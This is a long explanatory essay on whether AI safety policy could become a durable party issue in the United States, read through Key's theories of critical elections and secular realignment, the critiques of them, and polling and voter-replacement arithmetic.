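# Critical elections and secular realignment as models of how AI safety could become a lasting party issue in the United States

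## What it means for AI safety to become a lasting party issue

Democrats and Republicans have contested American elections since the 1850s, but neither party has kept the same supporters or positions. White Southerners, once among the most reliable Democrats, now vote mostly Republican. Two of the best-known models of how such changes happen come from the political scientist V. O. Key Jr. *A Theory of Critical Elections* (Key, 1955) described the critical election, in which the division of voters between the parties shifts sharply and the shift lasts. In 1959, Key added secular realignment, in which party loyalties drift over decades.

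Could AI safety, meaning policy to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, become a party issue in that lasting way, and would it happen in one election or gradually? The question is limited to the United States because Key studied American elections. Few scholars have applied his models to AI, so much of any answer is inferred from how older issues developed.

### Coalitions, loyalty and salience

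A party coalition is the set of voters, donors, activists and organisations that regularly support one party. Labour unions, for instance, have long belonged to the Democratic coalition. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) uses an invented country to explain how coalitions form. Its shepherds want a tariff on wool and its teachers want new schools. Either group might elect a president alone, but they have a better chance with a shared candidate, so the teachers accept more expensive wool and the shepherds accept the cost of the schools. The clergy join and get a Sunday ban on alcohol. The saloon keepers then organise a rival party and recruit the teachers and the coffee growers. Many elections later, voters see each party's policies as a natural worldview, although the combination came from bargaining. If Bawn and colleagues are right, an organisation with an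 intense demand about AI could get it into a party's programme while most voters were paying no attention.

Party identification is a voter's lasting sense of belonging to a party. A woman who tells pollsters every year that she is a Republican has it, even in a year when she votes for a Democratic governor. Gallup asks people whether they are Republicans, Democrats or independents, and then asks the independents which way they lean. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that in 2025, 45% of adults called themselves independents and 27% identified with each party. Only 10% of adults leaned toward neither party, so most independents leaned toward one.

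Salience is how much an issue weighs with voters compared with other issues. Someone can hold a firm view on testing AI models and still vote on the price of groceries. In its *Most Important Problem* series, Gallup asks people to name the country's biggest problem. About 1% name computers or technology, while between 28% and 38% named an economic problem from July to September 2026.

On a valence issue nearly everyone wants the same outcome and the parties compete over who can deliver it. Preventing terrorist attacks is one, since no candidate runs in favour of them. AI safety looks rather like this at the moment. Urwin (2026), in *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*, cites a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that held the technology back. (The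 question bundled two things together, and some respondents may have had stolen passwords in mind rather than catastrophes.)

A cross-cutting issue divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026) offers AI as an example. He puts the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley on the anti-AI side, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the Republican vice president, JD Vance, on the pro-AI side. He is mapping politicians, donors and advisers, and says that whether ordinary voters divide this way is a different question.

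### Changing party and changing one's mind

Issue alignment is the degree to which supporters of the two parties hold different positions on an issue. Electoral realignment is a lasting change in the groups of voters that support each party. The two are easy to confuse because both can produce the same pattern in a poll.

Climate change is an example of an issue that became more partisan. In 2001, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed rising temperatures on pollution from human activities. In March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. The partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer, grew from 20 points to 62. These figures don't show whether Republicans changed their minds about the climate or people who worried about the climate stopped being Republicans.

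Polls can show the parties dividing over AI safety without showing whether voters changed their opinions or their parties. Suppose a country has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 60 people in each party favour compulsory safety tests for AI models. In one case, 30 Democrats who opposed the tests come to favour them, and 30 Republicans who favoured the tests come to oppose them. In the other, everyone keeps their opinions, but those 30 Democrats become Republicans and those 30 Republicans become Democrats. Either way, each party still has 100 people, and 90 Democrats and 30 Republicans now favour the tests, a gap of 60 points. Only the second case is an electoral realignment, and a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after to know which had happened.

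Key studied who votes for whom. He defined a critical election by a "realignment within the electorate both sharp and durable", and he looked for it in the vote shares of New England towns because he had no opinion surveys for the 1920s. So if Democrats and Republicans come to disagree bitterly about AI safety but nobody's vote changes, there will have been no realignment of the kind Key described.

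*Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) concludes that the parties moved apart and voters re-sorted themselves between them, rather than rethinking their politics as a whole. It uses 47 questions from the National Election Studies, a long-running series of academic surveys, from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between a person's answer and their party identification, which the paper calls "issue partisanship", averaged only about 0.17 but rose by roughly 0.05 per decade. The correlation between answers on different issues, which it calls "issue alignment", hardly rose. If voters had been rethinking their politics as a whole, those answers should have become more correlated. The inference is indirect, since it rests on trends in correlations and not on the histories of individual voters.

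In *Changing Sides or Changing Minds*, Carsey and Layman (2006) used interviews with the same people in 1992, 1994 and 1996 about abortion, government services and help for African Americans. People who knew that the parties differed on an issue and cared about it tended to move toward the party that shared their opinion, while those who knew but did not much care tended to move toward their party's position. People who had not noticed a difference between the parties did neither.

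If the same holds for AI, the issue's low salience means that most Americans who learn that the parties disagree about AI safety would change their view of AI safety and keep their party. That would produce issue alignment without electoral realignment. More people might switch parties than the 1% who name technology as the country's biggest problem, because an issue can matter to someone without mattering most. But a realignment would need far more than 1%.

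### AI safety and the disputes around it

AI safety covers measures such as required testing, limits on training, and liability for catastrophes. Americans are also arguing about AI and jobs, children and chatbots, data centres, and preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. A voter's view on any of these issues need not predict their view on AI safety.

Urwin reports that 70% of participants in a 2026 study by the consultancy FGS Global expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. But a model could pass every test for catastrophic misuse and still put accountants out of work, and remedies such as retraining or taxes have nothing to do with testing. Child protection is about how consumer products treat young users. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" to teenagers, and California has passed a law on companion chatbots.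 These harms are grave, but they do not depend on the advanced capabilities that worry supporters of AI safety.

The dispute over preemption is about who may regulate AI. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes the December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Someone who wants strict federal safety rules could favour preemption for the sake of one national standard, and someone with no opinion about AI could oppose it because they support states' rights.

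Votes on AI safety are harder to interpret when legislators put safety and preemption in the same bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A senator may vote against it because they dislike the duty of care, or because they want to keep state laws that are stricter. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year preemption in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

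Candidates also mix the disputes. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who was running for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires new AI safety standards. When a $100 million pro-AI campaign group went after him, he told the news site Semafor that the group wanted control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment" (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). That statement doesn't mention catastrophe, and people could have voted for Bores over any of these issues.

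Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI, are the issue most likely to be confused with AI safety, because protest against them is loud and looks like protest against AI. Much of the argument is about money. When New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order for a moratorium, a White House official answered that if she was "serious about lowering costs" she should embrace Trump's energy policy, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). On the right, activists with ties to the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of around 2010, are demanding that Republicans stop ignoring the issue. The party split is also not what one would expect from a dispute over safety. Data Center Watch, which tracks these projects, found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large ones were Republicans and 45% were Democrats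 (TechYes, 2026). That may reflect little more than where companies choose to build.

Companies can resolve a complaint that a data center raises electricity bills by covering the increase, as Microsoft and OpenAI have already offered to do. That would not change the risk from the models they train there. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI may not care which county the data center is in.

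Opposition to data centres may still matter for AI safety. A moratorium on data centres would slow the training of new models whatever its supporters' motives, and people who meet at a planning hearing may later take up AI safety together. The two issues also divide the parties by similar amounts. *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, a summary of other organisations' polls by the consultancy Penta, reports a partisan gap of 11 points on the siting of data centres and 12 points on requiring a safety review before new models are released. But similar gaps do not show that the same people hold both views. A pollster would have to put both questions to the same respondents and correlate the answers, as Baldassarri and Gelman did for older issues. Without such a survey, opposition to data centres is not by itself evidence of people's views on AI safety.

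### Four conditions

AI safety would be a durable partisan coalition issue if four things were true of it:

1. The parties' politicians take opposed positions on it.
2. Voters can tell which party holds which position.
3. It affects which party people choose, or how loyal they are to the one they have.
4. All this lasts through several elections.

The list combines requirements that scholars have set out separately. *Critical Realignments and the Public Opinion Poll* (Geer 1991) takes from the best earlier work the rule that a realignment requires parties to polarise on a highly salient issue. The requirement that voters notice the difference between the parties comes from Carsey and Layman, and the requirement of persistence comes from Key.

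Geer also gives a reason to doubt that the parties will ever take opposing positions on an issue voters care about. Parties can now learn what the public wants from opinion polls, and should not campaign against it. If 80% of adults want safety rules kept, openly opposing AI safety would help the other party. Yet members of Congress have divided. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favouring a hands-off approach. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. This division may be consistent with Geer's argument because a politician can oppose a particular rule and still claim to support safety. Another possible explanation is that few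 voters are paying attention. Bawn and colleagues argue that parties serve their organised groups most freely where voters do not monitor them. If so, the division in Congress might shrink once the public looked closely.

Voters can worry about AI without seeing a difference between the parties on it. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 50% and 51% according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, but those figures don't show which party people would trust with the problem. In March 2026 Urwin judged that neither party had a clear strategy on AI, and Sanders and Schneier complained that few leaders were taking a strong stand. Without clear positions from politicians, voters have little basis for telling the parties apart.

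The effect on party choice is the hardest condition to observe, partly because an issue can keep voters in a party as well as move them to another. A Democrat who is fed up with her party over taxes might stay only because she trusts it on AI. A researcher who counted only voters who changed party would miss this effect.

Party identification can shift quickly, so one good year is weak evidence of lasting change. Counting independents who lean towards a party, Gallup found Republicans ahead by four points in the last quarter of 2024 and Democrats ahead by eight a year later. Gallup attributes the swing mainly to an unpopular president and to independents with weak party attachments, not to warmer feelings towards the Democrats. A gain for pro-regulation candidates in the 2026 midterms could fade just as quickly. GZERO Media expected those midterms to be the first in which AI itself was a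 kitchen-table issue. If we count from 2026 and take "several" to mean at least three national elections, we can't call AI safety a durable party issue until the November 2030 votes are counted.

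## Critical elections: a sharp change that lasts

Key called an election critical when people care unusually deeply, many of them take part, and the result divides the electorate along a new line. He thought the best sign of such an election was that the new division "seems to persist for several succeeding elections". In his 1955 article, he looked for critical elections in New England's voting records. Later writers expanded his fairly modest claims into much grander ones.

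### Somerville and Ashfield

In 1928 the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic, for president. Smith lost heavily to the Republican Herbert Hoover but gained ground in every New England state. Key followed the presidential vote from 1916 to 1952 in two Massachusetts communities. Somerville, next to Boston, had 104,000 people, many of them poor, Catholic, and immigrants or the children of immigrants. Ashfield was a farming town of 860 people, mostly Protestant and native-born.

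In Somerville the Democratic share of the vote climbed steeply from 1920. Ashfield had few Democrats in 1920 and even fewer in 1928. On a graph the two lines open like a pair of scissors, and they were still apart in 1952, when Key's figures end. (The year 1924 needed special treatment, because the Progressive candidate Robert La Follette took many votes that might otherwise have gone to the Democrats. Key added the two parties' votes together, which if anything makes the jump in 1928 look smaller.)

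Two communities could be unusual, so Key took the 30 or so Massachusetts towns and cities where the Democrats had gained most between 1920 and 1928, and a similar number where they had lost most. The averages of the two groups also stayed apart until 1952. Key had chosen these places because they had moved in opposite directions by 1928, so a gap in that year was expected. Its persistence is the evidence of a lasting change, because the two groups should have drifted back together if the swings had been accidents of one campaign.

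Key also had some evidence that Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, was the issue behind the shift. In 1930 Massachusetts voted on whether the state should keep enforcing it. Among towns with fewer than 1,000 people, the Democratic share rose by 6.2 points between 1920 and 1928 where more than 40% voted against enforcement, and fell by 1.2 points in the others. But many opponents of Prohibition were Catholics and immigrants who had other reasons to like Smith, so the figures can't show that Prohibition moved them. A researcher who found that the towns most worried about AI had swung to one party would face the same difficulty.

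### A surge that faded and a fall that lasted

To check that his method didn't find a realignment wherever he looked, Key applied it to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt won the presidency for the Democrats during the Great Depression. He took the 25 New Hampshire towns with the biggest Democratic gains between 1928 and 1932. Their Democratic vote rose sharply in 1932, but within a few elections it was back to about where it had been in 1928 relative to other towns. Key guessed that the Depression had driven loyal Republicans to vote for a change, and that they then returned to their party. He noted that town totals can't show what individuals did, but in a 1952 survey some Republicans said they had deserted the party in 1932 or 1936 and come back.

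The 1932 election may still have been important. Key compared places with one another, which works best when their votes move in opposite directions. Between 1928 and 1936 the Democratic vote grew almost everywhere in New England, and his graphs don't show that growth clearly.

In 1896 the places did not move in opposite directions either, but Key still counted the election as critical. Histories often describe it as a fight between rich and poor, because the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, championed indebted farmers. In New England, rich and poor alike moved to the Republicans. In Boston the average Democratic share of the vote across the city's wards fell from 58.2% in 1892 to 38.1% in 1896, and the loss was about 20 points in rich and poor areas alike. Key's figures for Massachusetts towns show how different the two elections were:

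| Population of town or city | Change in Democratic share, 1892–96 | Change in Democratic share, 1920–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | −19.3 points | +2.1 points |
| 2,000–2,999 | −20.5 points | +12.1 points |
| 10,000–14,999 | −19.8 points | +17.9 points |
| 50,000 or more | −17.6 points | +26.2 points |

In the 1890s, the size of a town made almost no difference to how much its vote shifted, while in the 1920s the Democrats gained far more in big cities than in villages. Key classed both 1896 and 1928 as critical elections because the shifts were sharp and lasting, with the first persisting until at least 1916.

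His explanation of 1896 begins with a financial panic in 1893, when a Democrat was president. Seven of New England's eight Democratic members of the House lost their seats in the 1894 midterm elections, before Bryan was a candidate. The Republicans blamed unemployment on the Democrats and presented themselves as the party of prosperity. Both parties wanted prosperity, so on this point the Republicans were winning a valence issue, although the parties disagreed sharply about money and tariffs. Similarly, after an AI disaster, voters might turn against the party in power for years without the parties ever disagreeing about whether AI should be safe. That would be an electoral realignment, but AI safety would not meet the four conditions for a party issue, which require opposed positions.

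The gains in the two elections also came from different people. In New England the total presidential vote in 1896 was only 3% larger than in 1892, but the Republican vote grew by 35.8% and the Democratic vote fell by 37.7%. This suggests conversion, in which people who already vote change sides. In 1928 the total vote was 34.6% larger than in 1924, and the Democratic gain was about as large as the whole increase. Many of Smith's supporters had probably not voted before, and political scientists call their arrival mobilisation. Many people were available to mobilise, since only about 49% of potential voters nationally had turned out in 1924, against roughly 80% in 1896. If AI safety brought new people into politics in the same way, polls limited to regular voters would miss many of them.

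Key called the November 1928 vote "perhaps the final and decisive stage" of a change already under way, though people who cite him often write as though everything had changed on that one day. The towns that swung to Smith had given La Follette heavy support four years earlier. Key also did not believe that the enthusiasm of 1928 could have kept voters loyal for a quarter of a century without later events to reinforce it. He allowed that every election might realign some voters, and that critical elections might differ only in how many they realign.

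### A new issue and a thirty-year rhythm

Key identified a type of election without explaining in general why such elections happen. Sundquist, in *Dynamics of the Party System*, built an explanation from the realignments of the 1850s, 1890s and 1930s. His explanation includes an invented example that Caughey, in *Development of the American Elections*, used to teach the theory at MIT. A community has a Progressive party that wants taxes for dams and a Conservative party that does not. Then the question of whether to allow a saloon splits both parties, which makes it a cross-cutting issue.

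What follows depends on the party leaders. If both parties accept the saloon, most of the people who changed sides in the quarrel drift back, and Sundquist calls the result a minor realignment. The more lasting effect is on young people who chose their first party at the height of the argument. If the Progressives accept the saloon and the Conservatives oppose it, some voters agree with their party about dams but not about drink. Some of them switch, others stay because of family, friends or a job they owe to the party, and a few give up on both parties. The new dividing line between the parties reflects both issues.

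Sundquist also thought that an existing party might absorb a protest party, as the Democrats did with the Populists in the 1890s, or that a new party might replace an old one, as the Republicans replaced the Whigs in the 1850s. Caughey adds that established politicians usually try to keep the new issue out of party politics. AI safety today resembles the saloon issue before party leaders had taken sides. Sundquist's reasoning implies that if both parties came to accept compulsory testing of AI models, few voters would switch parties permanently, however heated the debate had been.

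The political scientist Walter Dean Burnham went further and treated critical elections as part of a recurring cycle. Young gives a historian's account of this cycle in *Is America in the Midst of a Political Realignment?* Burnham divided American politics into stable periods, which he called party systems, with breaks around 1828, 1860, 1896 and 1932. Within each period, the parties keep fighting over the same issues while society changes and discontent builds. When a big disruption such as a depression comes, third parties appear because the old parties can't handle it. The two main parties then take opposite sides on the new question at a critical election.

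The breaks are 32, 36 and 36 years apart. Burnham didn't think this was a coincidence, and wrote of a "remarkable uniform periodicity". His statistics support the dates less neatly than that phrase suggests. According to Wikisum's *Burnham*, a set of graduate students' notes on his 1970 book, his test on the parties' votes found significant breaks in 1854 and 1874. The notes also report that an analysis of six states found breaks in 1893–95 and 1927–31. The 1874 break falls in the middle of one of his stable periods.

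The theory is also easy to fit to whatever is happening. In 2016 Young argued that that year's election met almost all of Burnham's criteria. In his account, globalisation was the disruption, Ross Perot's 19% of the vote in 1992 was the third-party warning, and Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton had taken opposite sides on trade. A reader objected that trade had been an issue since the early 1990s. Young replied that a realigning issue can simmer for decades and that its champion need not win. In the same reply he wrote that he did not expect Trump to win in 2016 or to be renominated in 2020, but Trump did both. This shows how little the model helped with the forecast, though it doesn't refute the argument about trade. Anyone could now make an equally persuasive case with AI in place of globalisation.

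By Burnham's timetable, the next critical election was due between about 1962 and 1970. None came that met the usual strict criteria, according to *Cycles in American National Electoral Politics, 1854–2006* (Merrill, Grofman and Brunell, 2008). Caughey describes the next two decades as "waiting for the realigning election that never came". The party coalitions changed gradually instead.

### Mayhew's objections

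The most thorough criticism came from David Mayhew, a political scientist at Yale. *Electoral Realignments* (Mayhew 2000) split the theory into 11 claims that could be checked against the record, and his book of the same name (Mayhew 2002) checked 15. Some of his verdicts appear in Wikisum's *Mayhew*, another set of student notes. Mayhew thought it a mistake to sort elections into critical and ordinary ones, because changes in the vote come in large, medium and small sizes. Without that distinction, a regular interval between critical elections makes little sense. He doubted that pressure builds for decades, since recent events usually explain better why voters moved. The famous cases don't fit the theory very well either, since turnout and public concern were not especially high in 1932 and no great change in policy followed 1896.

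Mayhew thought historians had overrated 1896, according to a review in the Claremont Review of Books, and he argued that the elections of 1874–76, 1912, 1920 and 1948 were important. He accepted that 1860 and 1932 mattered enormously, but he did not want to build a general theory on cases as extreme as a civil war and the country's worst depression. He wrote that voters may change course because of "a scandal, a fancy, a blunder, a depression, or a world war".

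These arguments had some practical importance because Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, wanted to create a lasting Republican majority like the one that followed 1896. In *Karl Rove*, Nyhan (2007) called realignment theory antiquated and pointed to Mayhew's book. If Mayhew was right about 1896, that election was a poor model for Rove's plan.

The reviewer for the Claremont Review of Books complained that several of the 15 claims came from only one or two scholars, and that a theory should be judged by its core. That seems fair, since Mayhew's strongest objections are to Burnham's claim that realignments come at regular intervals and to the sharp division of elections into two kinds. Key had not committed himself to either, and his suggestion that elections differ only in how many voters they realign is close to Mayhew's view.

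Part of Mayhew's evidence against a regular rhythm was weak. He relied on a study that counted runs, or consecutive elections won by the same party. If the parties won at random, the 38 presidential elections from 1856 to 2004 should have produced about 19.5 runs. Merrill and colleagues counted 16, which is too close to 19.5 to rule out chance. But they showed that with so few elections, the test would miss a perfectly regular 24-year cycle about half the time. In 77 House elections, they found 18 runs, when chance would give 39.

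They then used spectral analysis, which breaks a series of numbers into cycles of different lengths. Party strength in the House rose and fell over about 26 years, and in the Senate over about 28. The presidential vote also had a cycle of about 26 years, but the evidence for it was weaker. Each cycle runs from one party's high point to its next, so a party is ahead for only about 13 years at a time. Burnham had claimed that realignments came every 30 to 38 years. The changes were mostly gradual, although the three scholars accepted that a few had been abrupt. Their results weaken Mayhew's case against regular cycles but don't show that Burnham was right, and neither argument gives a reason to expect a realignment over AI in any particular year.

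### Did the famous realignments happen?

Some elections may have brought sharp and lasting change even if realignments don't follow a timetable. Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, defended this part of the theory against Mayhew but did not address the claims about causes and consequences. He defined a realignment as a substantial and durable shift in the parties' national balance of power, which could take several elections. He then compared the Democrats' average share of the presidential vote and of House seats in successive periods.

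From 1896 to 1928 the Democrats' average share of the presidential vote was 6.3 points lower than in the period before, and from 1894 their share of House seats was 11.5 points lower. In the next period, which began in 1930–32, they gained 10.5 points of the presidential vote and 16.4 points of House seats. Campbell also tested his dates by moving the start of each period up to 16 years earlier or later. The 1930–32 break passed this test easily. For the House, 1894 gave a larger effect than any of the nearby dates. For the presidency, 1900 and 1904 fit slightly better than 1896, but not significantly.

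The case for 1896 is the most open to dispute. Those figures leave out a few elections that a statistical routine flagged as unusually influential, including 1912, when the Republicans split and the Democrat Woodrow Wilson won. With 1912 included, the drop in the Democratic presidential vote after 1896 is only about 4 points and could be due to chance. It is reasonable to treat 1912 as exceptional, but a sceptic could fairly object that the election removed is one that doesn't fit the pattern. The result for the House is stronger because it holds with every election included.

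Other researchers found no sharp change in the 1890s. Stonecash and Silina, in *The 1896 Realignment*, found no abrupt shift in presidential or House results in 1896. Lichtman, in *Critical Elections in Historical Perspective*, used county election returns and party registration, and concluded that voters had not moved as the theory predicts in either the 1890s or the 1930s. Some of the disagreement is about how quickly a realignment must happen. Campbell's idea of a realignment allows it to take several elections, so evidence against a sudden change in one year doesn't weaken it much.

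A realignment can be hard to recognise as it happens because much of the initial surge may be temporary. Campbell counts the 1894 election as a real realignment, but he estimated that about two thirds of the Republican surge that year was temporary. The temporary boost was worth about 14% of House seats and the lasting one almost 7%. If candidates who favour AI safety rules ever have a similarly good year, most of their gains could disappear even if the rest began a lasting shift.

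Second, Campbell found a realignment that the usual lists leave out. The Democrats held only about 30% of House seats after the elections of 1868 and 1872. In 1874 they won 63%, and they did not fall below 45% again until 1894. The change came at the end of Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government remade the politics of the defeated South. Campbell suggests that changes in institutions may have contributed more to it than changes in voters' opinions. If so, a sharp and lasting shift in seats can occur without much change in what voters think.

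With this addition, Campbell counts four realignments since the Civil War. The first three began in 1874, 1894 and 1930, at irregular intervals of 20 and 36 years. The fourth came in stages, beginning in presidential elections in 1968 and in House elections only in 1994. Campbell attributes the delay to the time Republicans needed to build a party in the South. Each of the first three followed a depression that had begun the year before. If those three are any guide, a sudden realignment over AI is more likely to follow a shock that voters feel directly than to come at a regular interval.

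### What national totals can miss

Much of this dispute arises because scholars mean different things by a realignment. Merrill and colleagues found at least five meanings in the literature: a change in the dominant party, the dominant ideology, the social groups that support each party, the regions that support each party, or the issue that divides the parties. Campbell tested only for a change in the balance between the parties, and his definition lets realignments vary in size and length. Key's comparison of Somerville with Ashfield was about the groups that support each party, which can change a good deal while the national result hardly moves.

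Key's figures for 1896 show that one election can produce a lasting shift in one part of the country and a temporary one in another. In the eight states outside the South that moved most towards the Republicans, including all of New England, the party's average share of the vote rose from 52% in 1892 to 67%, and it was still 61% in 1908. In Colorado, Idaho, Montana and Nevada it fell from 38% to 18%, but recovered to 42% by 1900 and 58% in 1904. The 1928 election also produced both kinds of shift, and the large Republican gains in the South soon disappeared.

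Campbell deliberately left out shifts that cancel each other out across the country. This omission is particularly relevant to AI, because a cross-cutting issue could easily produce such shifts. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans switched parties over compulsory safety tests, national totals would show no change. Key's comparison of towns would detect the switch, provided that the people leaving the Democrats and the people joining them lived in different places.

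## Secular realignment: change over decades

In 1955, Key allowed that every election might realign some voters. Four years later he made that idea the subject of an article, *Secular Realignment and the Party System*. He used "secular" much as economists do, to describe a trend that continues for decades despite year-to-year fluctuations, not to mean "non-religious."

Savage's *Political Realignment*, an encyclopedia entry, gives his definition. In a secular shift, members of one group change parties over several presidential elections, for reasons that do not seem to depend on "the peculiar factors influencing the vote" in any one of them. Catholics who became a little more Democratic at every election for 30 years, whoever was running, would fit this definition, but Catholics who voted for Al Smith in 1928 because he was Catholic would not.

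Key still thought that some elections were critical, bringing wider and more durable shifts than others, but he suggested that the rise and fall of parties might owe a good deal to long trends. Each election could then be a stage in an almost continuous "creation of new loyalties and decay of old", a phrase that Brady and Wilkins quote in *Secular Realignment in the United States, 1937–2010*. If so, there may be no single election that realigned the country. A secular realignment over AI safety might consist of one group, perhaps people under 30, becoming slightly more attached to one party at each election for decades.

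### Conversion, migration and replacement

Conversion, in which voters change parties, can be slow. A Democrat might start voting Republican for president, spend ten years calling herself an independent, and only then call herself a Republican. Brady and Wilkins mention voters' judgements of the parties' past policies as one cause of gradual change.

Migration within the country can explain why regions change sides, and it can decide who wins a state, but it can't explain a national shift in party loyalty. When a Republican couple retires from Ohio to Florida, Florida becomes slightly more Republican and Ohio slightly less, but the national number of Republicans stays the same.

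In generational replacement, older voters die and younger ones reach voting age, so an electorate can change even if no one switches parties. This depends on people keeping the party they choose when young. Fisher (2019), in *Generational Replacement and the Impending Transformation of the American Electorate*, argues that most do, citing Americans who came of age during the Great Depression and supported the Democrats for decades. But his account includes a large exception, the Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964. They backed the Democrat George McGovern in 1972 much more strongly than their elders did, and have leaned Republican ever since.

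Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, measured all three mechanisms. They used the records of 143 million voters in the 29 states, plus the District of Columbia, where people can register as members of a party. For each county, they calculated how the Democratic share of Democrats and Republicans changed between 2008 and 2018, and then divided the change among its causes. If a county starts with D Democrats and R Republicans, and some cause changes those numbers by ΔD and ΔR, its contribution is approximately:

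(R × ΔD − D × ΔR) / (D + R)²

A hypothetical county has 600 Democrats and 400 Republicans. If deaths and new young voters together add 50 Democrats and leave the number of Republicans unchanged, the formula gives (400 × 50) / 1,000², or 2 points. If 50 Republicans become Democrats instead, it gives 5 points. A convert has more effect than a new voter because the other party also loses a voter.

Over the ten years, the Democrats' local gains came mostly from new and returning voters, while the Republicans' came largely from people who switched parties. In counties that became more Democratic, replacement accounted for 46.9% of the change, and another 41.5% came from adults over 25 joining the register and people of any age rejoining or leaving it. Even in these counties, switches between the two parties slightly favoured the Republicans. In counties that became more Republican, people changing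 their registration accounted for 48.6% of the shift. Moving house accounted for only 12.0% of the change in the counties that became more Democratic and 14.1% in those that became more Republican.

The figure for converts may include some conversions that happened long before the records show them, because people can vote Republican for 20 years before they change their registration.

### How fast replacement can work

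In a hypothetical electorate of 100 people split evenly between two parties, 18 voters leave over ten years, nine from each party, and 18 new voters arrive, 60% of whom choose the same party. That party ends up with 50 − 9 + 10.8 = 51.8 voters, a gain of only 1.8 points. In general, the change in a party's share equals the fraction of the electorate replaced multiplied by the difference in support between those who enter and those who leave, which here is 0.18 × (0.60 − 0.50). At this rate, the party would need more than 50 years to reach 60%, because the entire original electorate would have to be replaced first.

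The real rate of replacement is a little lower than 18%. *Overall Youth Turnout Down From 2020 But Strong in Battleground States* (2024), by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, reports that over 8 million people turned 18 between the 2022 and 2024 elections. According to the Pew Research Center, 15 million people reached voting age between 2014 and 2018, while the number of eligible voters among Baby Boomers and older generations fell by 10 million, mainly because of deaths. An op-ed quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Democratic Majority Emerging After All?* gives similar rates, with about 4 million people joining an electorate of 258 million each year and 2.5 million dying.

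Over ten years, 40 million people would enter the electorate and 25 million would leave. If the original 258 million are evenly divided between the two parties, the leavers split 50–50 and the entrants split 60–40, the party that the entrants favour would finish with 51.5%. The entrants would make up just under 15% of the new electorate.

Young people also vote less than their elders. About 49 million people aged 18 to 29 could vote in 2026, nearly a fifth of the electorate, but they cast only 11% of the votes in that year's midterms (CIRCLE, 2026). If these 12 years of new voters had split 60–40 and everyone older had split evenly, the favoured party would have won 51.1% of the vote.

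If the first generation to grow up with chatbots chose its party based on AI safety and split 60–40, one party's lead among eligible voters would grow by about three points in ten years. In Gallup's polls, the balance between the parties moved by 12 points between late 2024 and late 2025, so a pollster could easily miss the effect of a decade of generational replacement.

Turnover among voters between elections is a poor measure of replacement because most of it comes from people drifting in and out of voting. The data company Catalist (2025) found that 26 million people who voted in 2024, about 17% of the total, had not voted in 2020. That share is close to the hypothetical rate for ten years, but the change took only four. About 30 million people who had voted in 2020 did not vote in 2024, and many of them may vote again.

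Replacement shifts the vote faster when the generations differ more. Fisher simulated an electorate in which each generation kept voting as it had in 2016, when the Democrats won the popular vote by 2.1 points, and Generation Z voted like the Millennials before it. In the simulation, replacement alone raised the Democratic lead to 4.8 points by 2020. A lead grows twice as fast as a party's share, so this equals a gain of about 1.35 points in share, nearly as much in four years as the earlier calculation gave in ten. For 2032 he projected a Democratic gain of 5 points even if Generation Z were no more Democratic than everyone else.

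Young and new voters have not consistently favoured the Democrats. In 2024, according to Catalist, new voters gave the Democratic candidate less than half their votes for the first time in its data, which go back to 2008. (Many of these voters were not young, but as a group they were younger than those who had voted before.) In the 29 states where people register by party, the Democrats' share of first-time registrations fell from 36% before the 2020 election to 29% before the 2024 one. CIRCLE found that young men and young white voters favoured the Democrats again in 2026. Generational replacement moves an electorate steadily only if successive cohorts lean the same way, so a single cohort that cared about AI safety would not be enough.

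### Seventy years of Gallup polls

Brady and Wilkins looked for secular realignment in more than 700 Gallup polls taken between 1937 and 2010. Over that period, the share of Americans who called themselves Democrats fell from more than 50% to about a third.

They found no election after 1932 that met Key's standard for a critical election, which requires lasting change. Geer's argument about opinion polls would explain why, and he suggests that only gradual change of the kind Key described in 1959 may remain.

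The national figures don't fit Key's definition perfectly, however. He wrote of people moving from party to party, but the Republicans' share of the electorate also fell over the period, and they never became the largest group. Independents gained the most, growing from about 16% of the electorate in the late 1930s to more than a third. Political scientists call this loosening of party ties dealignment. Campbell thinks that scholars exaggerated it and that it was a stage in a realignment, in which people left one party some time before settling in the other. Independents were also more loyal to a party than the label suggests. Brady and Wilkins estimate that those who leaned Democratic had an 87% chance of voting for the Democratic House candidate, compared with 18% for those who leaned Republican.

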